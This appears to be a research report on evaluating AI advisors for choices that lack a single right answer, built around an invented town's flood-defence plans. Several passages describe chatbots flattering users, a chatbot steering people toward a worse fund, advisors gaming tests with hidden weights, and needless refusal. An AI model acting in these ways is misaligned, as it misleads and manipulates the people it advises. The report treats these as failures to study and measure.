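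*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users of a list of possible answers. An expert recognises the right answer whenever the list contains it, however long the list is. A guesser picks from the list at random. If the right answer is one of three entries, the expert is always correct and the guesser is correct a third of the time.

A resident with firm priorities resembles the expert and could find the right plan in a list of three or ten. A resident with no view on the weights is closer to the guesser, and a longer list makes their pick more arbitrary. The comparison is loose, though, because a photograph has a right answer, while a resident who truly leaves three plans unranked makes no mistake by picking one at random. The expert and the guesser are also formulas, so the model can't show how often real people behave like either.

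### What people ask for and what they want

Cheng and colleagues say people use a chatbot as an oracle when they ask it for a judgement, a decision or a script on a personal matter. An example is someone asking what their fitness goals should be, rather than asking for ways to identify them. The study's 52 volunteers donated 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Over that time, the share of their personal questions that asked for a decision rose, and the share that asked the chatbot to map out the options fell.

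The volunteers had mostly not noticed how often they asked chatbots for decisions. As a group, they ranked this fourth among the eight roles they gave chatbots, though it was the most common, and only 12 correctly named their own most frequent role. When asked how an AI system should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgement, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and only six leaned towards being told what to do.

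Some people may be unable to cope with choosing, at least for a while. One volunteer blamed "decision overwhelm". Another let the chatbot decide during stressful periods but preferred to work things out alone once life returned to normal. An advisor that always used the same form would suit this second volunteer in only one of those situations. People who ask for a decision also may not follow it, and Cheng and colleagues counted only the requests.

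People seem to ask AI systems for verdicts more readily than they ask each other. In an experiment, 520 participants each discussed a decision they were unsure about, either with an AI system or with what they believed was another participant. Requests for a verdict, called oracle requests, made up 20.0% of the messages to the AI system and 11.1% of those to the supposed human. The supposed human was actually a language model, so its style of reply may explain some of the difference.

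The answers people receive may also shape their next questions. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or one that did neither. Oracle requests made up a slightly larger share of messages to both chatbots that took a side (5.4% and 5.5%) than to the balanced one (4.4%).

Developers can change the form of a model's answers. When Cheng and colleagues told models that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone, the models gave fewer ready-made judgements. When the models had to guess the user's goal, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed that the user wanted a fast answer 49–58% of the time, while smaller open-weight models guessed this at most 8% of the time.

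Cheng and colleagues also retrained the open-weight models to leave more of the judgement to the user, then had 200 people compare the old and new answers. People preferred the old answers overall, but chose the new ones when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. Training an advisor on immediate approval will therefore tend to produce one that gives verdicts, even if its users would rather think the choice through.

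### Does a verdict need the right reasons?

A recommendation usually comes with reasons, and a person can accept one and reject the other. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, varied the two separately. Their 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas. In one, they had to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If a participant valued caring for others above achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision that fitted those values. Three AI advisors then replied, and the participant chose which one to ask about a similar decision. The table shows the advisors' replies to a participant with those values, and the results for all eight dilemmas.

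| Advice | Fits the person's values | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Go, because being there shows you care | Decision and reason | 31% |
| Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | Decision only | 29% |
| Stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | Reason only | 40% |

Park and colleagues' experiment gives little evidence that people choose advisors by their reasons, though they suggest that people like to hear an alternative that appeals to their own values. A simpler explanation is that two of the three advisors recommended the same decision, so they had to share the participants who agreed with it. If participants ignored the reasons entirely and wanted the other decision 40% of the time, the remaining 60% would split about evenly between these two advisors, which is close to what happened. The two differed only in their reasons and did equally well,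 within the margin of error. The experiment does suggest that a questionnaire about values is a poor guide to which recommendation a person wants to hear.

Participants then considered the same advisors for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, and could reject all three. They rejected all three in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, but in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. Many people who would consult an advisor apparently want to make the final decision themselves. But every advisor gave one confident verdict, so the study can't show whether people would have preferred a shortlist.

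### Presenting the range of reasonable answers

An advisor can also set out the views that reasonable people hold instead of ranking anything. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to do it without a special prompt. A model wrote several answers to each question, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for an answer was

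R = α₁ × coverage + α₂ × uniqueness + format,

where α₁ and α₂ set how much the first two parts count. Coverage is the share of views on a reference list that the answer includes. Uniqueness is the number of distinct views in the answer divided by the number it lists, and the last part rewards a consistent layout.

Suppose the reference list for the flood plans has four views, those of homeowners, taxpayers, conservationists and downstream farmers. A model that lists the homeowners' view twice in different words, along with the taxpayers' and conservationists' views, scores three quarters on both coverage and uniqueness. Listed views are matched one to one with reference views, so repeating a view doesn't increase coverage.

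On a separate test of how well the answers covered the reference views, a model with three billion parameters averaged 46.7 after training, compared with 27.2 when Fu and colleagues only prompted it to give several perspectives. The trained model's score fell from 54.6 with five reference views to 42.3 with ten. The reference lists began as machine-written perspectives that people later reviewed, and the model got no credit for a view missing from them.

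For the council, a range of views would complement the shortlist but could not replace it. The range might include views the residents have already ruled out, such as the reasonable view that habitat matters more than safety. It also wouldn't show which plan each view supports, so an advisor would still have to work that out from each group's weights.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, even risky ones, though it may express concern. It also allows people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who wants a quick restaurant recommendation would probably endorse that reliance. Some of the volunteers who donated their chat histories might not endorse theirs, since 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like.

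Anthropic also forbids deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice", and warns Claude never to assume that an unhelpful response is safe. Claude can refuse to rank the flood plans and still meet this standard if the refusal is specific. For example, it could say that the council's agreement about safety doesn't settle the choice, which the council can check. Saying only "it depends on your priorities" would be too vague to use. On political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and avoid unsolicited opinions. That default probably covers a dispute over a town's flood defences, but the council has asked for advice, so Claude's opinion would not be unsolicited.

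OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models. It accepts that models often face questions with no morally correct answer that everyone can agree on, and that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. Models should be objective unless explicitly instructed otherwise. When they act on a user's behalf, they should favour reversible steps and avoid bad surprises. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet. Written rules can't guarantee the behaviour, since models almost always chose a side in the test on clinical dilemmas.

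None of these rules determines whether a town with unsettled priorities should get a single recommendation or a shortlist. But both companies let customers adjust many defaults, so the council can specify the form of the advice before the advisor scores any plans. The council could require a list of every plan that comes first under some admissible weighting, the priorities each plan suits, and the name of the rule behind any recommendation. A resident who asks which plan the advisor would build can still get a direct answer, as long as the answer includes the weights.

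## How can advice be evaluated when there is no correct answer?

Evaluators normally test an advisor by comparing its answers with the correct ones. The choice between Wall, Wetland and Pumps has no correct answer, so evaluators may instead check whether the town chose the plan the advisor named, whether residents liked the advice, or whether they followed it. Bad advice can score well on each of these measures.

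### Three misleading measures

Suppose 100 towns like this one can't rank Wall and Wetland, and 50 end up building each. An advisor that always names Wall will match the final choice half the time, while one that accurately reports that the towns' preferences leave the choice open will never match it. An advisor can also match more often by swaying the councils, and it will match every time if they build whatever it names. Cheng and colleagues point out that most research on reliance uses tasks with verifiable answers, where relying too much means following wrong answers. That definition is hard to apply to personal questions.

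Satisfaction has a different flaw, because residents will probably like advice that favours whichever option they already lean towards, Wall or Wetland. An advisor trained on their ratings would therefore learn to agree with all of them. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing view. People liked these chatbots, although the advice could make them less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right.

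Expert ratings don't solve the problem. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked chatbot answers above Reddit's top-voted advice for effectiveness and warmth, but they judged only the text and not what happened to anyone who acted on it. Ratings may not even show whether advice has any influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donation decisions did not differ between the groups.

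Judging an advisor by how many people follow its advice rewards persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested how well 19 models could change people's political attitudes, in experiments with more than 76,000 participants. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in research of this kind, how developers trained and prompted a model affected its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the individual did. A developer could therefore get more people to follow an advisor without improving its advice.

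### When most people follow the advice

The same institute ran the largest trial so far of what people do with personal advice from AI. In the first version, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to nine groups. In eight groups, participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. These groups differed in whether the researchers' instructions to the model stressed safety, whether those instructions asked for actionable advice, and whether the model had personal information about the participant. The ninth group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies.

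Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Participants followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In both groups, people who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being.

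The researchers later expanded the trial to 6,474 adults and added two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. 山下 (2026) reports in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動* that between 74.6% and 79.3% of people with a personal problem followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group. The article also reports that well-being again showed no lasting gain.

The trial is good evidence that people say they act on a chatbot's advice. It is weaker evidence that they do, because participants reported their own actions and may have wanted to please the researchers. It also can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than talking to nobody, since every group had a conversation.

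The trial by Luettgau and colleagues provides even less evidence about options that people can't rank. It measured how serious each problem was, but not whether the participant could rank the possible solutions. Someone who can't rank two jobs and takes the one the chatbot names hasn't necessarily relied too much on the chatbot. We also wouldn't expect that person to be happier than if they had taken the other job, so good advice on such a choice might not improve well-being. The trial also didn't compare recommending one option with offering a shortlist. The closest comparison was between actionable and general advice, and there was no reliable difference in how many people followed each.

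In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the model flattered them more. This doesn't prove that flattery was the cause, but it is another reason not to use adherence as a target.

### Tests that don't need a correct answer

Evaluators can still check whether the advice fits what the residents have said. None of the following tests requires a utility function for the town.

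**The advisor should never recommend a dominated option.** The evaluator gives the advisor the four flood plans and checks that it doesn't recommend Dykes. If Wall+ is available, the advisor shouldn't recommend Wall either. A stricter version of the test removes Wetland and Pumps. Recommending Dykes would still be a mistake, because Wall beats it under every admissible weighting.

People don't reliably catch such mistakes themselves. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the experimenters told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share who chose the better fund fell from 64% to 34%.

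An advisor could pass this test by always choosing the safest plan and using the other criteria only to break ties. It would never recommend a dominated plan, but it would ignore what the residents said about cost and habitat.

**Advice should stay the same when only the wording changes.** The four plans can be listed in 24 orders and the three criteria in six, which makes 144 versions of the same question. The evaluator can also describe the plans by cost instead of affordability. The advice should include the same plans and conditions every time. Language models can answer an identical question differently each time, so the evaluator should also repeat one version many times to see how much of the variation is due to wording. Passing this test doesn't show that the advice is useful, because an advisor that lists every plan whatever the question would also pass.

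**Advice should change when a decisive preference changes, and only then.** To test this, the evaluator starts with the residents' agreement that safety matters at least as much as either of the other two criteria, then adds one statement at a time.

| Added statement | Plans that can still come first |
|---|---|
| None | Wall, Wetland, Pumps |
| Safety should carry at least 40% of the weight | Wall, Wetland, Pumps |
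| Safety should carry at most half of the weight | Wetland, Pumps |
| Safety should carry more than 70% of the weight | Wall |

The 40% statement sounds like support for Wall but rules out none of the three plans. An advisor that simply follows the latest remark will switch to Wall and fail. As in the flat-sharing benchmark, the evaluator should give credit only when the advisor correctly handles both a change that settles the choice and one that does not.

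An advisor can also game this test by secretly using the admissible weights closest to equal and reporting only the winner. It will name Wetland in the first three cases and Wall in the last. Each answer is a plan that could come first, and the advice changes only when it has to, but the residents never chose those weights.

**The advisor should disclose any weights or rule it added.** A second analyst should be able to reproduce the recommendation from the scores, the residents' statements and the advisor's explanation. The evaluator can also change the case to check whether the advisor used the rule it named. For example, an advisor that recommended Pumps by minimax regret should switch to Wetland when the wall contractor withdraws.

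An advisor could satisfy this requirement by burying the rule in pages of small print. Even a prominent disclosure may not help. In the fund experiment, telling people about the bank's financial interest did not change their choices. That disclosure was about a motive rather than a method, but the result suggests that evaluators should also ask residents which rule the advisor used and which plan another rule would have favoured.

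**An advisor should avoid both false certainty and needless refusal.** If the residents have agreed only that safety counts at least as much as the other criteria, an advisor that presents Wetland as the town's preference is falsely certain. If they have also given safety more than 70% of the weight, an advisor that won't name Wall is refusing needlessly. In either case, it is also needless to refuse to rule out Dykes. The evaluator should count the two errors separately, because an advisor can avoid false certainty by always refusing and avoid needless refusal by always giving a verdict.

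The table shows how four simple strategies would do on all of these tests with the original four plans.

| Strategy | No dominated plan | Stable wording | Right changes | Disclosure | No false certainty | No needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all four plans | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Refuse to rank any plans | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Always name Wall | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
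| Use hidden weights close to equal | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Every strategy fails at least two tests, but each also passes at least half of them. An average score would hide serious faults, so evaluators should require an advisor to pass every test. They should also use new cases each time, since a developer could train an advisor to handle these particular flood plans.

These tests require the evaluator to know which weights are admissible, which is easy in an invented town but hard in a real one. An advisor could pass every test with an answer that no resident understands, so evaluators also need to study the people who receive the advice.

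### What medicine has learned from decision aids

Medical researchers have decades of experience with this problem. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites for people facing a choice such as whether to have joint surgery or cancer screening. They set out the decision, explain the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters to them. A Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or no intervention.

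| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (out of 100) | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Feeling uninformed (out of 100) | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about one's values (out of 100) | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Informed choice that matches one's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
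| Regret | No difference | 22 |

The reviewers had high certainty in all of these results except the match between values and choice, where their certainty was moderate. Consultations lasted only about a minute and a half longer when clinicians used the aids during them.

The knowledge result is the easiest to apply to an AI advisor. Even when a choice has no right answer, it often depends on factual questions that do. An evaluator can ask residents which plan is cheapest and how Wall performs in severe rain, then check whether the advice improved their answers.

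The match between values and choice is much harder to measure. Suppose a resident rates the importance of safety at 9 out of 10, habitat at 7 and affordability at 5, then chooses Wall. A researcher who looks only at the top-rated criterion will count this as a match, because Wall is the safest plan. One who turns the ratings into weights will count it as a mismatch, because Wetland scores 70 and Wall 52. If the resident's ratings are rough and several weightings fit them equally well, neither verdict is justified. A fairer measure would count a choice as a mismatch only if it has no support from any weighting that fits the resident's statements.

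*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 articles on randomised trials of 43 methods that decision aids use to help people work out what matters to them, such as ranking the features of a treatment or dividing a fixed number of points between them. The methods reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's values by four percentage points. They also lowered decisional conflict, a measure of how uncertain and uncomfortable people feel about a choice, by a fifth of a standard deviation. Witteman and colleagues caution that results differed greatly between some of the trials they combined.

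Multi-criteria decision analysis produced the best match between values and choices. This is encouraging for the methods in the flood example, but part of the advantage may come from how the match is measured. The analysis shows people which option best fits their ratings, and researchers may then use similar ratings to judge whether the choice fits. Someone who accepts the calculation will do well on that measure, even if the ratings were guesses.

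Lower decisional conflict can also be misleading. A resident who can't rank Wall and Wetland has good reason to feel torn, and an advisor could relieve that feeling by falsely telling them that Wetland is best. Relief is a good sign only if the resident can still say what they would be giving up.

Many trials don't measure whether people's choices match their values. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, an older review of 86 studies, found that only 13 reported this. In the Cochrane review, only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to the combined result on values. The older review also found that researchers had written 36 of the 59 knowledge tests for their own study, which makes the results harder to compare.

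### A study of the form of advice

Decision-aid trials show that structured help is usually better than little or no help. They don't show whether an AI advisor should give a verdict or a shortlist. To find out, researchers would have to keep the advisor the same and vary only the form of its answer. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) used a similar design, in which 3,793 participants had either no AI help, a language model, or a version that encouraged them to reflect. But the tasks tested known biases and weren't decisions from the participants' own lives.

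A new study could recruit adults who must make a real decision within six weeks, such as which of two jobs to take, and exclude urgent medical and legal decisions. Participants would describe their options and priorities and then take the small improvement test, with improvements to each option in turn. Those who left their two leading options unranked would enter the main study. The advisor would score the options with each of them, and the researchers would randomly assign the form of the answer:

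- the scores alone
- a single verdict
- the same verdict, with the rule behind it and the option that another rule would favour
- a shortlist, with the priorities each option suits

The researchers would also randomly select one of the two leading options for each participant. In both verdict groups, the advisor would recommend the selected option, using a rule that favours it. If the advice has no influence, about half of the participants who choose either option will choose the selected one. A share well above half would show influence, because the random selection doesn't depend on what participants already wanted. An ordinary adherence rate can't separate influence from agreement.

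A random recommendation is defensible only if the participant has no preference, so researchers have to screen participants carefully. The consent form should explain that the advice may follow different rules. After participants record a choice, but before they act on it, the researchers would reveal how they picked the recommended option and let participants reconsider.

The study would have four main outcomes:

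- Influence: how many people choose the picked option?
- Second thoughts: how many change their choice after learning how the researchers picked it?
- Understanding: can people say which options their own priorities rule out and which they leave open?
- Delay: how many are still undecided after six weeks?

The study should measure delay, because a shortlist might leave people unable to decide. It should also measure regret and decisional conflict so that researchers can compare the results with those for decision aids.

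The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people in each group of their five-day trial of relationship advice, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Influence is a yes-or-no outcome, and measuring it requires more people. Suppose 65% of people choose the option the advisor picked after a plain verdict, and 55% do after a verdict that names its rule. To have a 90% chance of detecting that difference, after correcting for three planned comparisons, researchers need about 640 people per group, or 2,560 across four groups. If a fifth drop out or don't decide in time, the researchers must start with 3,200. If one applicant in three has unranked options, they must screen about 9,600.

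That is a large study, but the screening could be a short online survey, and the enlarged trial of personal advice had twice as many participants in its main stage. A cheaper first version could compare only the two kinds of verdict. It would need to start with about 1,250 people for about 500 in each group to reach a decision. Neither version would show how a divided council responds to advice, because running the same experiment on councils would require hundreds of them.

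The results could favour any of the forms. If naming an option hardly changes what people choose, as Cheung's donation experiment might suggest, a plain verdict does less harm than critics fear. If it does change their choices, but naming the rule removes most of the effect, developers have a simple remedy. If naming the rule makes no difference, as with disclosure in the fund experiment, the case for a shortlist is stronger, as long as it doesn't leave many more people undecided.
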